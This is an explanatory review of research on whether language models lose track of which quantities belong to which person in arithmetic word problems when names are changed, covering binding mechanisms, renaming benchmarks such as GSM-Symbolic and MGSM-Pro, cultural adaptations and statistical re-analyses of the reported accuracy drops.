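# Variable binding in language models: do unfamiliar names disrupt multi-step problem solving?

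## What variable binding is and how it could fail

In research on language models, variable binding means keeping track of which attribute belongs to which entity within a text. An entity is a person or thing, and an attribute is whatever the text assigns to it, such as a colour, a city or a number of pens. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a red, a green and a blue square, where binding links each colour to its own square. Psychologists have long asked how the brain does this, a question they call the binding problem.

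When a passage mentions two things of the same kind, a language model has to keep track of which details belong to which. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses a passage in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asks which city Bob lives in. A model can learn in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand and store that fact in its weights, the numbers that stay fixed once training ends. But the link between Bob and Thailand exists only in the passage, so the model has to form it in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing the text.

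Arithmetic word problems ask for more than that, because the attributes change as the story goes on.

### One problem and its wrong answers

A simple example is the problem "Ana has 12 pens and Ben has 5. Ana gives Ben 3, then Ben doubles what he has. How many pens does Ben have?" Ben goes from 5 to 8, and 8 doubled is 16. The arithmetic is easy, so most mistakes come from losing track of who has how many pens, and each of these mistakes gives a different wrong answer. The last two rows of the table apply when the problem also includes the sentence "Carl has 7 pens", which is a distractor, meaning text that does not affect the answer.

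| Answer | Working | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | (5 + 3) × 2 | Nothing |
| 30 | (12 + 3) × 2 | Swapped owners: Ben starts with Ana's 12 |
| 10 | 5 × 2 | Missed transfer: Ben never receives the 3 pens |
| 4 | (5 − 3) × 2 | Wrong direction: Ben gives 3 pens away |
| 23 | 16 + 7 | Carl's pens join the total |
| 20 | (7 + 3) × 2 | Carl's number stands in for Ben's |

The answers 30 and 20 are the clearest binding errors, because the calculation is sound in both but one number is assigned to the wrong owner. An answer of 23 reflects a different error, in which the 7 is still assigned to Carl but is wrongly counted. A distractor test that records only right and wrong answers therefore does not distinguish between these two failures.

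The other two answers, 4 and 10, are harder to interpret. A model that mixed up giver and receiver would answer 4, but so would a model that treated "gives" as a cue to subtract. An answer of 10 could mean that the model never updated Ben's total, or that it never planned to add. The choice of numbers can also make errors harder to tell apart. If Carl had owned 2 pens instead of 7, using his number for Ben's would also give 10, the same answer as a missed transfer.

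### What renaming changes

Renaming changes the names in a problem consistently and keeps the structure, the numbers and the answer. For example, the two people could be called Ovrik and Teblun throughout. These are out-of-distribution names, a term that covers both names that are rare or absent in a model's training data and names that are rare in that kind of problem. Nebuchadnezzar is of the second kind, because the name appears in many books but seldom in problems about counting pens.

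For an ordinary computer program, renaming changes nothing. Here is the problem as five lines of code:

```
ana = 12
ben = 5
ana = ana - 3
ben = ben + 3
ben = ben * 2
```

Write `teblun` for `ben` on every line and the result is still 16. The computer uses the name only to find the same storage slot again, so any string will do as long as no other slot has it. Logicians call this property alpha-equivalence. Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, give the textbook case: "the function that takes x to x + 1" and "the function that takes y to y + 1" are one function. (Names in English are not quite so empty. "Ben" suggests a man, which gives a reader one more clue that "what he has" refers to Ben; "Teblun" offers no such help.)

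A neural network has no labelled storage slots and starts instead from a table that assigns a learned vector, a long list of numbers, to each item in its vocabulary. Işık and Li describe a problem with this design. The vectors for Ana and Ben must differ, or the network could not tell the two apart. But once later computation depends on those differences, it may also depend on everything else that training has encoded in the vectors, such as how common the name is or what sort of text it appears in. Nothing in the standard design restricts the network to checking whether two names match. Işık and Li built a modified network in which renaming provably cannot affect the outcome, a guarantee that ordinary language models lack.

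Even without a guarantee, a network may still handle new names correctly. In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) proved that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, can learn an abstract relation and apply it to symbols that were not in their training data. The proof covers a large family of relational tasks and assumes enough training data. It does not show that any particular model can do this with word problems, so experiments are needed to determine whether a model is sensitive to new names.

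A component called a tokenizer cuts text into units called tokens, which the model reads. Common words are single tokens, while rarer ones are split into known pieces. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of "cryptocurrency", which becomes "crypt", "ocur" and "rency". An invented name therefore reaches a model as a few familiar fragments, which the model has to treat as one person.

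Real names also split into tokens unevenly. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) examined nearly half a million first names in 12 tokenizers and found that 47.2 percent of names associated with non-Hispanic White people could be encoded directly as a single token, against 17.6 percent of those associated with non-Hispanic Black people. In all 12 tokenizers, male-associated names were more likely to have a single token than female-associated ones. Swapping one set of names for another may therefore change the number of tokens as well as the familiarity, and either could cause a drop in accuracy.

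### Looking inside a transformer

A transformer is a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Most of a layer's computation happens within one position. The exceptions are the attention heads, small components that copy information between positions. In a language model, they can copy only from earlier tokens to later ones.

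This one-way flow of information affects how binding can work. When the model processes "Ben has 5", information about Ben can reach the position of the 5, but information about the 5 cannot reach the earlier position of "Ben". When the question comes, the model must select the right number from everything held at earlier positions. Models seem to have more than one way to do this, including the use of abstract tags that Feng and Steinhardt call binding IDs.

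Researchers find out what a given position contributes by activation patching, which some papers call an interchange intervention. It takes three steps:

1. Run the model on a variant of the problem, say one where Ben starts with 6 pens and the answer is 18, and save the activations.
2. Run it on the original problem, but at a chosen position and layer overwrite the residual stream with the saved vector.
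3. Read off the answer.

If the swap changes the answer from 16 to 18, that spot was carrying Ben's starting number. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) describes such swaps as the standard tool for studying binding.

The same method can be used to study a failure. Suppose a model gets 16 with Ana and Ben but 30 with Ovrik and Teblun. Copying activations from the successful run into the failed one shows which are sufficient to restore 16. Copying in the other direction shows which are necessary for the correct answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls these two directions denoising and noising. A patch made late enough will nearly always restore the answer, whatever the original fault, because by then the saved vector already contains the answer. Restoring the answer with an early patch, at the names and their numbers, is much better evidence about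 binding.

### An older dispute

Cognitive scientists were arguing about whether neural networks can bind variables long before language models existed. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn considered a network that represents a thought as a set of active features. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" would activate John-as-agent, loves, Mary-as-patient, Bill-as-agent, hates and Sally-as-patient, but "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" would activate the same six. (A bare set containing Ana, Ben, 12 and 5 has the same defect, which leads to the swap that yields 30.) A separate feature for every full combination would fix this but would require an absurd number of features. They also pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", as expected if the mind is a symbolic system that builds both sentences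 from the same parts. They argued that networks could at best be the hardware on which such a system runs. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), Smolensky replied with a way to bind using vectors alone, by multiplying each value's vector by its variable's vector and then adding the products.

In a toy version, Ana has 12 pens and the vector [1, 0], and Ben has 5 pens and the vector [0, 1]. Multiplying each vector by its owner's number of pens and adding the results gives [12, 5]. Swapping the owners gives [5, 12], so the two situations no longer have the same representation. Multiplying [12, 5] by Ben's vector entry by entry and adding the products returns Ben's 5. In Smolensky's full scheme, the values are vectors too, and the product contains every entry of one vector times every entry of the other. Recovery can be exact as long as no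 variable's vector is a weighted sum of the others.

The toy example also shows one way names could matter. Suppose Ben's vector is [0.6, 0.8], which partly overlaps with Ana's. The stored sum becomes [15, 4], and the same simple readout now returns 12.2 for Ben instead of 5, because it includes part of Ana's pen count. A better readout would still recover the 5. Binding by vectors can therefore be present but imprecise, though whether unfamiliar names cause anything like this in real models is an empirical question.

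The dispute continues. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), including Smolensky, report that they replaced the internal representations of trained networks, among them seven large language models, with tensor products fitted to those representations, and that the networks' behaviour stayed largely the same. They could also edit the bindings. When they moved "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer in a model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if the sentence had described the lawyer as clever.

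Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, present evidence on the other side from a small transformer that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had trained on miniature languages, in which nonsense words such as "dax" and "fep" stand for coloured discs. Accuracy should not depend on which word goes with which colour, but it did. On one sentence pattern, with the examples in a fixed order, accuracy was 62 percent when green was the colour that the examples showed only on its own, and 16 percent when it was yellow. The network and its vocabulary were tiny, so this result alone does not establish that large models behave the same way. It does show that a transformer can look systematic on the test its makers chose and still be sensitive to arbitrary labels. The two papers do not really conflict on this point, because a network can have structured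 bindings that work more reliably for some symbols than for others.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that language models bind variables reliably only when the names and phrasing in a word problem resemble their training data, so unfamiliar names or added distractors cause them to attach quantities to the wrong owner. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, call this "fragility of variable binding" and infer it from the behaviour of one small model. The usual evidence is a flip, a problem that a model solves in its original wording but fails after a change that should not matter. However, a flip has at least six other possible explanations.

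- Weak arithmetic: the model gives every number to the right owner and then miscalculates, which will look like an effect of renaming if the new version also has larger numbers.
- Faulty planning: the model has the quantities straight but chooses the wrong operations or the wrong order, for instance doubling Ben's pens before the transfer and arriving at 13.
- Misleading word meanings: a new name brings in an association that interferes, as "April" might in a problem about months, so what hurts is the name's meaning and not its rarity.
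- Sensitivity to format: almost any change in wording or layout shifts the model's answers, and names are just one of the things that changed.
- Memorised problems: the model met the original problem in training, which is a real risk with GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school word problems from 2021, and the new names stop the text from matching what it memorised.
- Chance: the model solves problems like this one only some of the time, and this time it did not.

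A model can often solve a problem and fail its renamed version by chance alone. Suppose it gets a certain kind of problem right 80 percent of the time whatever the names are, and its successes on the two versions are independent. It will then solve the original and fail the renamed version in 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 percent, of pairs, even though renaming has no effect. It will fail the original and solve the renamed version just as often, but a study that counts only the first kind of pair will leave these out.

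## Renaming people and things in arithmetic word problems

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a paper from a group at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates that a program can fill with new names and numbers. Many later renaming tests build on it. A template for the problem about Ana and Ben might read "{A} has {x} pens and {B} has {y}. {A} gives {B} {z}, then {B} doubles what he has", with the answer 2 × (y + z). Each template also sets conditions on the values. In this one, z could not exceed x, because Ana cannot give away more pens than she has. The real templates often require one number to divide evenly by another, so that the answer is a whole number.

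The group generated 50 versions of each problem, giving 50 parallel test sets of 100 problems. They checked ten versions of every template by hand and rechecked any problem that fewer than two models could solve. They then tested 25 models using a prompt with eight worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step.

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that when they changed only the names, average accuracy stayed close to the score on the original problems. When they changed only the numbers, it fell further and varied more from set to set. They show the names-only results as charts, and their table of averages covers only the versions in which both changed. In those versions, Gemma2-9B fell from 87 to 79.1 percent, while GPT-4o fell only from 95 to 94.9. They still called the spread of scores under new names "striking and concerning", since a child who understood the mathematics would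 not vary like that. However, a later re-analysis argues that several of the paper's findings are not statistically significant.

New numbers make a poor test of binding, because they also change the arithmetic. Gemma2-9B got 98.9 percent of its individual calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3 percent on the new versions. That looks like nothing, but over four calculations the two rates compound to 95.7 and 93.4 percent, so slips in arithmetic could account for about two points of the model's eight-point drop. Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga, in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*, left the names alone and changed only the numbers in 92 GSM8K problems. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 88 percent to 60.4 with numbers up to 99, and to 19.3 with numbers up to 9,999. Across their six models, the share of wrong answers that contained nothing worse than a miscalculation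 rose from 25 percent on the original problems to 62 and then 70 percent. (Faulty reasoning became more common too, so larger numbers disturb more than the sums.)

The names-only result is more relevant here, but it can't show whether rare names disrupt problem solving. Mirzadeh and colleagues counted foods, places and currencies as names, and they deliberately replaced names only with common ones.

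### Moving the problems to other countries

Karim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Cultural Translation*, used names much further from the usual ones. They rewrote 1,198 GSM8K problems for Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, the Solomon Islands, Somalia and Suriname, keeping every number. They used GPT-4o to identify the culturally specific words, compiled local replacements, and swapped them in with a script. In one problem, Lisa and Peter, who sell chocolate bars, became Momna Janjua and Yusra Shah, who sell Sai bhaji.

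Each of 14 models answered every problem three times, and a problem counted as solved only if all three answers were correct. The main reported drops in accuracy range from 0.3 percentage points, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the Haitian version, to 5.9, for Llama 3.1-8B on the Somali version. The detailed results also include a drop of 6.3 points, for Phi-3 Medium on the Solomon Islands version.

The scoring rule probably makes these drops look bigger. A model with a 98 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will succeed on all three attempts 94.1 percent of the time. If adaptation lowers the chance to 97 percent, that figure falls to 91.3 percent, so a loss of one point per attempt becomes a drop of nearly three points in the score.

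Karim and colleagues counted flips in both directions. On the Somali version, Llama 3.1-8B failed 185 problems it had solved in the original wording and solved 114 it had failed, a net loss of 71 of the 1,198 problems (5.9 percent). For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the Haitian version, the counts were 20 and 17. The researchers applied McNemar's test, which checks whether the two counts differ by more than chance would allow. The difference was significant in all six countries for five of the 14 models and in none for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Saba.

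Mistral Saba, whose training data came partly from the Middle East and South Asia, lost only 0.3 points on the Pakistani version. Karim and colleagues suggest that cultural familiarity helped. It may have, but the model also lost only 0.3 points on the Haitian version, where that training would have given it no obvious advantage.

Tomar, Sahoo and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free*, ran a similar test on six open models, using versions of all 1,319 GSM8K test problems adapted to African, Indian, Chinese, Korean and Japanese settings. Averaged over five ways of prompting, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by 13 points on the African version and 8.7 points on the Japanese one. Gemma-3-27B lost no accuracy on the African and Japanese versions and gained 1.3 points on the Chinese one. Gemma's results would be hard to explain if unfamiliar names disrupted binding in general. The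 names in those three versions may have been familiar enough to Gemma, but nobody measured that.

### What changed along with the names

Neither study can attribute its drops to names. Tomar and colleagues also changed currencies and everyday scenarios, and Karim and colleagues replaced 54 kinds of item, from family members to musical compositions. Some of the failures that Karim and colleagues print have an obvious source in the other changes:

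- A pet shop's dogs, cats and birds became "maroodi", "shabeel" and "gorgor" in the Somali version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the last of these, the replacement for birds, to be giraffes. It gave them four legs each and counted 68 legs instead of 48.
- Filling a pool cost "$.1" per cubic foot in the original and "HTG .1" in the Haitian version. GPT-4o read this as one gourde and answered 120 instead of 12. Karim and colleagues suggest that gourdes rarely appear with decimals, but the loose decimal point may have mattered as much.
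- A man gives his wife an anniversary getaway in the original, which calls for two plane tickets. In the Solomon Islands version the gift goes to a "tambu man", or father-in-law, and GPT-4o bought one ticket. That is a reasonable reading of the new text, so the official answer may no longer be right.

The script also produced some damaged sentences. One Moldovan problem has "Aleksandr work was to mow the lawn, which took her 4 hours", with a missing possessive and a pronoun that no longer fits. A mismatched pronoun could cause a binding error by leading the model to assign a quantity to the wrong person, even if it had no trouble with the name Aleksandr. The Surinamese version of another problem has ". 75 gift bags", with a space after the decimal point. Karim and colleagues corrected the data over several rounds, but these faults remained in the examples they published.

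Here too, the text gets longer when the names get rarer. In the chocolate problem, each first name became a first name and a surname. In the lawn problem, three new names increased the length from 104 tokens to 109.

An analysis of 18,887 wrong answers gives some idea of how much each change contributed. A language model sorted the answers into six types, and the researchers checked 50 by hand. Mathematical reasoning errors made up 54.7 percent, calculation errors 34.5 percent, misunderstood family relationships 4.5 percent, currency and unit errors 4.0 percent, misread problems 1.5 percent, and unclear cases 0.8 percent.

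Those shares understate the effect of foreign words, because they include problems that the models got wrong anyway. Each adapted version produced roughly 440 more errors on average than the original problems, and currency and relationship errors account for about 190 of those. These figures are rough because the breakdown lists 3,276 errors for Llama 3.1-70B, almost the same number as for the 8B model, while the larger model's accuracy implies only about a thousand.

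Karim and colleagues also compared how often each kind of item appears in the problems and in the errors. Money-related items appear in 35.2 percent of problems but 44.8 percent of errors, and food and drink appear in 14.4 percent of problems but 22.2 percent of errors. People and their roles appear in 90.7 percent of problems and 89.2 percent of errors, so names are not over-represented. This suggests that names are not the main cause of errors, but the evidence is weak because nearly every problem contains a name and problems about money may simply be harder.

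### Changing only the names

Changing one thing at a time is a better test. *MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026) does this for 248 GSM8K problems in nine languages and tests 18 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It has three sets of variants, one with new names, one with new numbers and one with both, and each set has five versions of every problem. Most of the new names are for people, and a few are for cities, mountains and pets. The table gives accuracy in percent for eight of the models.

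| Model | English, original | English, new names | English, new numbers | Nine languages, original | Nine languages, new names | Nine languages, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0 | 96.3 | 94.4 | 90.2 | 89.1 | 86.2 |
| GPT-5 | 96.8 | not reported | 92.8 | 81.5 | not reported | 75.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0 | 96.4 | 91.5 | 83.9 | 83.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 98.4 | 96.6 | 92.7 | 80.6 | 79.5 | 74.2 |
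| GPT-4.1 | 96.4 | 94.7 | 81.5 | 79.5 | 79.1 | 65.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.6 | 94.4 | 81.6 | 71.6 | 71.7 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 95.2 | 93.4 | 68.9 | 51.8 | 52.3 | 34.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.3 | 80.5 | 56.0 | 62.0 | 59.7 | 39.1 |

Averaged over the nine languages, the effect of new names on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 1.6 across the 17 models with a names-only score. New numbers lowered accuracy in all 18 models, by 3.3 to 22.9 points. The pattern from GSM-Symbolic therefore holds in newer models and in other languages.

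The small changes under new names are not just noise. In English, 14 of the 17 models did worse with new names, usually by one or two points. The replacements were ordinary names, so rarity is an unlikely reason. Memorisation of the original problems would fit better, since any change of name would then lower accuracy somewhat. In Chinese, 14 of the 17 did better. Xu and colleagues explain that many names in the older translated problems were English ones spelled out by sound, and that they asked native speakers for local names instead (in Swahili, "Carla" became "Zainabu"). The gain in Chinese is consistent with familiar names helping a little. But in Japanese, where the researchers made the same kind of change, 16 of the 17 models did worse, DeepSeek V3 by 4.8 points. Familiarity cannot account for all of these results, and the researchers do not explain the difference.

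Xu and colleagues also made versions with a distractor, a sentence that uses a name from the problem and sounds relevant. In a problem about selling duck eggs, for example, they added that Janet's uncle brings her 41 apples every week. With both new names and a distractor, GPT-5 averaged 79.5 percent over the nine languages, compared with 81.5 on the originals. For models also scored with new names alone, adding the distractor lowered the score from 89.1 to 88.4 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, from 79.5 to 75.9 for DeepSeek V3, and from 52.3 to 42.9 for Llama 3 70B.

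If unfamiliar names disrupt binding, new names and distractors might be worse together, because the model would have an extra quantity to misplace and less familiar owners to attach it to. Among problems that already had new numbers and a distractor, changing the names as well moved average accuracy by between −1.5 and +0.5 points. GPT-5 had the largest loss, from 75.0 to 73.5 percent. This is also the closest result to a names-only comparison for that model.

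### Larger and newer models

Model size does not have a consistent effect. In the tests by Karim and colleagues, Llama 3.1-8B lost 4.5 points on average over the six countries, and the 70B version lost 3.2. With Gemma 2, the larger model lost more, an average of 2.5 points for the 27B model and 1.7 for the 9B. In MGSM-Pro, all three sizes of Gemma 3 gained between 0.1 and 0.5 points from new names.

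Newer models handle new numbers much better, with the average loss falling from 12.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 4.4 for Gemini 3 Flash. New names left less room for improvement, but older models had the largest English losses. Gemma 2 27B lost 9.8 points and Gemma 3 27B lost 1.2, while Qwen 3 32B lost 4.4 and Qwen 3.5 27B lost 1.2. Gemma 2 27B also lost 16.6 points in French. Age alone does not explain this, because the smaller Gemma 2 9B gained slightly in both languages. Xu and colleagues turned off extended reasoning where they could and set it to the minimum elsewhere, so the results may differ with more reasoning.

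### Do rarer names do more damage?

The hypothesis predicts that unfamiliar names disrupt problem solving, but none of these tests isolates that effect. The country adaptations use unfamiliar names but change too much else, while GSM-Symbolic and MGSM-Pro change less but use common names.

In *Robustness of Named Entity Replacements for In-Context Learning*, Goodarzi, Kagita and colleagues (2023) compared name frequency directly with accuracy, using a list of 4,250 first names from mortgage applications. They gave two small models, Flan-T5-XL and GPT-J, five worked examples followed by a question, and replaced the main character's name in the examples, the question or both.

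How common a name was did not correlate with how much it changed accuracy. Neither the number of tokens in the name nor perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, explained the changes. All three results count against the idea that rare names reduce accuracy. However, the test was weak for arithmetic because Flan-T5-XL solved only about one in ten GSM8K test problems to begin with, so its score had little room to fall. The best and worst names changed that score by less than a point.

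The changes were larger on bAbI, a collection of short puzzles about things like who is where. The best names raised accuracy by 8 points on one task, and the worst name lowered it by 2.5 points on another. But on the task with the 8-point gain, even the worst name raised accuracy by 2.6 points over the original prompt. The replacement procedure put the same name into all the examples, and that repetition may have helped regardless of the name. The 8-point figure also comes from a majority vote over prompts with ten different names, and voting can raise accuracy by itself.

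Changing a name can change a model's answer even when the model doesn't confuse who owns what. In one of their prompts, a worked example about a boy with lollipops came before a bakery question that named nobody. Flan-T5-XL correctly answered 10 loaves when the boy was called Douglas, but answered 40 when he was called Jason. It had multiplied 20 by 2 instead of halving it, so the name affected its choice of operation.

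### Whether numbers went to the wrong owner

None of these studies reports how often a model assigned a quantity to the wrong person. Karim and colleagues sorted errors into six types, and a swapped owner would fall under mathematical reasoning, which covers more than half of all the errors they counted. Xu and colleagues sorted errors on the problems with new numbers as linguistic, logical or arithmetic, and a swap could count as linguistic or logical. They did not sort errors on the problems with new names.

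The published examples do not contain a clear swap either. Besides the legs, the gourdes and the plane tickets, Karim and colleagues show a model that adds 50, 70, 140 and 240 and gets 400 instead of 500, and another that applies the same reduction for absent guests twice. In an example from Tomar and colleagues, Jim watches two hours of television and reads for half as long, three times a week, and the question asks for his total over four weeks. Mixtral-8x7B correctly answered 36 hours. When Jim became Rohan, Musa, Li, Sujin or Ken, it forgot the "three times a week" and arrived at 12. (The official scoring then recorded two of these answers as 8, because the model had listed television and reading separately.)

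Jim's problem involves only one person, so the model could not have assigned his hours to anyone else. The same is true of the problem about Janet's duck eggs and of many others in GSM8K. An average over all of GSM8K could therefore hide a binding failure that appears only when two or more people have quantities of the same kind.

The method Yang and colleagues used on new numbers could find such errors. They had a language model rewrite each solution as a formula, using the letters from the template, and then compared that formula with the correct one. For Ana and Ben, the correct formula is 2 × (y + z). A model that started Ben with Ana's pens would produce 2 × (x + z), and one that forgot the transfer would produce 2 × y, so the formula shows which mistake the model made, whatever the numbers are. Yang and colleagues recorded only whether the formulas matched and never changed the names.

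## A statistical re-analysis, and prompts that write the bindings down

Długosz and colleagues proposed that language models failed GSM-Symbolic because they lost track of who had what. They re-ran the test on 20 of its 25 models, leaving out OpenAI's four and one that did not run on their hardware. All 20 are small, with 2 to 27 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a network). They wanted to find out which of the reported drops in accuracy were larger than chance would produce. They then varied the prompt to look for possible causes of those drops.

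### Fifty versions of one problem

Each model gave 100 answers to original problems and 5,000 answers to variants. But the variants come from only 100 templates, and a model's answers to versions of the same template tend to be right or wrong together. A model that misunderstands a sentence about sharing pens will probably misunderstand it again with other names and numbers. In the re-run, the largest model, gemma-2-27b-it, got all 51 versions right or all 51 wrong for 56 of the 100 templates. Gemma-2b, a much weaker model, did so for 40. Extra versions of such a problem reveal very little about how the model would do on a different problem, so an analysis that treats them as independent will report far too little uncertainty.

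Długosz and colleagues therefore used a mixed-effects model, which they write as:

```
Correct ~ Variant + (1|Id)
```

"Correct" records whether the language model solved a problem. "Variant" is 0 for an original and 1 for a generated version. The term "(1|Id)" gives each template its own baseline difficulty, because some templates are hard in every version. The analysis produces an odds ratio comparing variants with originals, and a value below 1 means that the variants were harder. For gemma-2b the ratio was 0.42, so if the model had a 50 percent chance of solving an original, it would have about a 30 percent chance of solving a variant from the same template.

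To measure the uncertainty, they refitted the model 2,000 times, each time on 100 templates drawn at random, allowing repeats and keeping all versions of a template together. The confidence interval covers the middle 95 percent of the resulting estimates.

### How much of the drop remains

Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the variants, at the usual 5 percent level. But 20 tests at that level would produce one false positive on average even if the variants had no effect. After the researchers applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many tests, only phi-2 still showed a significant drop, from 60.0 to 39.7 percent.

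The other models may still have been affected. Nineteen of the 20 scored lower on the variants, and the average loss was 5.3 points. With only 100 originals, a loss of that size is hard to distinguish from chance in any single model. The agreement between models is some evidence of a real effect, but it is weaker than it might seem because they all answered the same 100 originals and many are versions of one another. If those originals happened to be a little easier than the variants, every model would show a drop.

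Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, had already reached a similar conclusion from the published totals. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants (Gemma-7b, phi-2 and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1) and one, Llama3-8b, did significantly better. The results for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b look doubtful. The table by Mirzadeh and colleagues gives Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version identical scores and spreads on the variants, and likewise for the two versions of Llama3-8b. In the re-run by Długosz and colleagues, Gemma-7b lost 0.3 points instead of 24.4, and Llama3-8b lost 7.6 points instead of gaining 13.6.

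Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper. They had tested whether the average score on the 50 variant sets differed from the original score, and found significant drops for most models. That test treats the original score as exact, although it comes from 100 problems. They accept that their results are not significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues, but they reject those assumptions because they would expect a solver with real understanding to show no chance variation. They show that Gemma2-9B fails this standard even when only the names change. This does not settle whether new names make problems harder, since changing names can correct as many answers as it spoils.

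A newer estimate of the drop is smaller. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) corrected ambiguous templates, translated them into 14 other languages and tested open models. Accuracy on the variants was 3.1 points lower overall and 1.7 points lower in English. The 95 percent interval for English runs from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 4.0, so there may be no loss in English.

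### Larger numbers in the variants

One template is about a woman who gets out toys for her nephew. In the original problem there are 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62, so the tube held 14. In one variant the numbers are 71, 47, 30 and 238, and the answer is 90. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that this template could never generate the original problem, because it requires at least 85 bouncy balls.

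Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 got this variant wrong. It added 71, 47 and 30 to make 158 instead of 148, then subtracted 238 from that sum instead of subtracting the sum from 238, and concluded that the problem contained an error. It did not confuse the blocks with the rings.

Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that they widened the number ranges slightly to get enough valid versions, but say that overall the range did not increase significantly. Długosz and colleagues checked this with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two sets of problems in the share of numbers at or below any given value. The gap was 0.12, or 12 percentage points, with the variants shifted towards larger numbers. They give a p-value below 0.001, which is too low because the test treats numbers from the same template as independent. Counting the numbers in the two sets is still enough to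 confirm the shift.

They then added number size to their statistical model. Their measure is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of all whole numbers written in digits, so each extra digit adds about 1. For the toy problem, it rises from 5.1 to 7.4. It excludes fractions, decimals and words such as "twice", and it does not measure how hard a particular calculation is.

After this adjustment, only four of the eight drops remained significant, those of phi-2, gemma-2-9b, Mathstral-7B and Meta-Llama-3-8B. Correcting for multiple tests as well left only phi-2's. For Phi-3.5-mini, larger numbers are a convincing explanation, because the odds ratio moved from 0.33 to 0.59. Ivanova and colleagues had reached the same view of this model by measuring its accuracy on plain sums, from which they estimated that the larger numbers in the toy template alone would lower its score by 4.5 points. The odds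 ratio for gemma-2b moved only from 0.42 to 0.49, but that was enough to raise the p-value from 0.030 to 0.081.

### Five prompt formats

Długosz and colleagues kept the eight worked examples from the original prompt but rewrote the solutions in four ways. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35.

- The original prompt tells the model to think step by step. Its solution repeats that Leah had 32 chocolates and her sister 42, adds them to make 74, and subtracts 35.
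- The simple prompt drops that instruction and describes each calculation: first work out how many chocolates the sisters had in total, then subtract those they ate.
- The structured prompt starts with a section headed "Given", which lists Leah's chocolates, her sister's chocolates and the number eaten, each with its value. A section headed "To find" states the target, and the calculations follow under "Solution".
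- The simple code prompt asks for a short Python program, with lines such as `chocolates_leah_before = 32`. A computer then runs the program, so the model does not have to do the arithmetic.
- The structured code prompt asks for the same kind of program, with comments that mark the given quantities, the target and the solution.

The "Given" list is a way of writing bindings down. A model that has trouble tracking who has what can make the list first and refer to it while calculating. Długosz and colleagues tried the four new formats on the eight models that had shown a significant drop.

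### The case for binding in gemma-2b

Gemma-2b's accuracy still dropped significantly with the simple prompt but not with the structured one. The researchers take this as a sign of fragile variable binding, because the variants stopped being harder once the model had a list that matched values to objects. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent and the odds ratio before any adjustment for number size.

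| Prompt | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.42 | 0.22 to 0.91 | 0.030 |
| Simple | 21.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 | 0.13 to 0.51 | below 0.001 |
| Structured | 12.0 | 14.5 | 1.54 | 0.71 to 3.72 | 0.295 |
| Simple code | 14.0 | 13.4 | 0.92 | 0.45 to 2.05 | 0.835 |
| Structured code | 16.0 | 13.4 | 0.70 | 0.37 to 1.54 | 0.359 |

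A drop that is statistically significant with one prompt and not with another may still be about the same size in both. Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*, warn against treating such a change in significance as a real difference. Gelman's blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares p-values of 0.2 and 0.005 from two identical experiments. The first looks like no evidence of an effect and the second like strong evidence, but the two results are only about 1.1 standard errors apart.

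Długosz and colleagues do not report a direct test of whether the drop changed between prompts. For gemma-2b, however, their intervals suggest that it did. The intervals for the simple and structured prompts do not overlap, and the two estimates are roughly three standard errors apart. (This is the most striking pattern among eight models, so some of it may be luck.)

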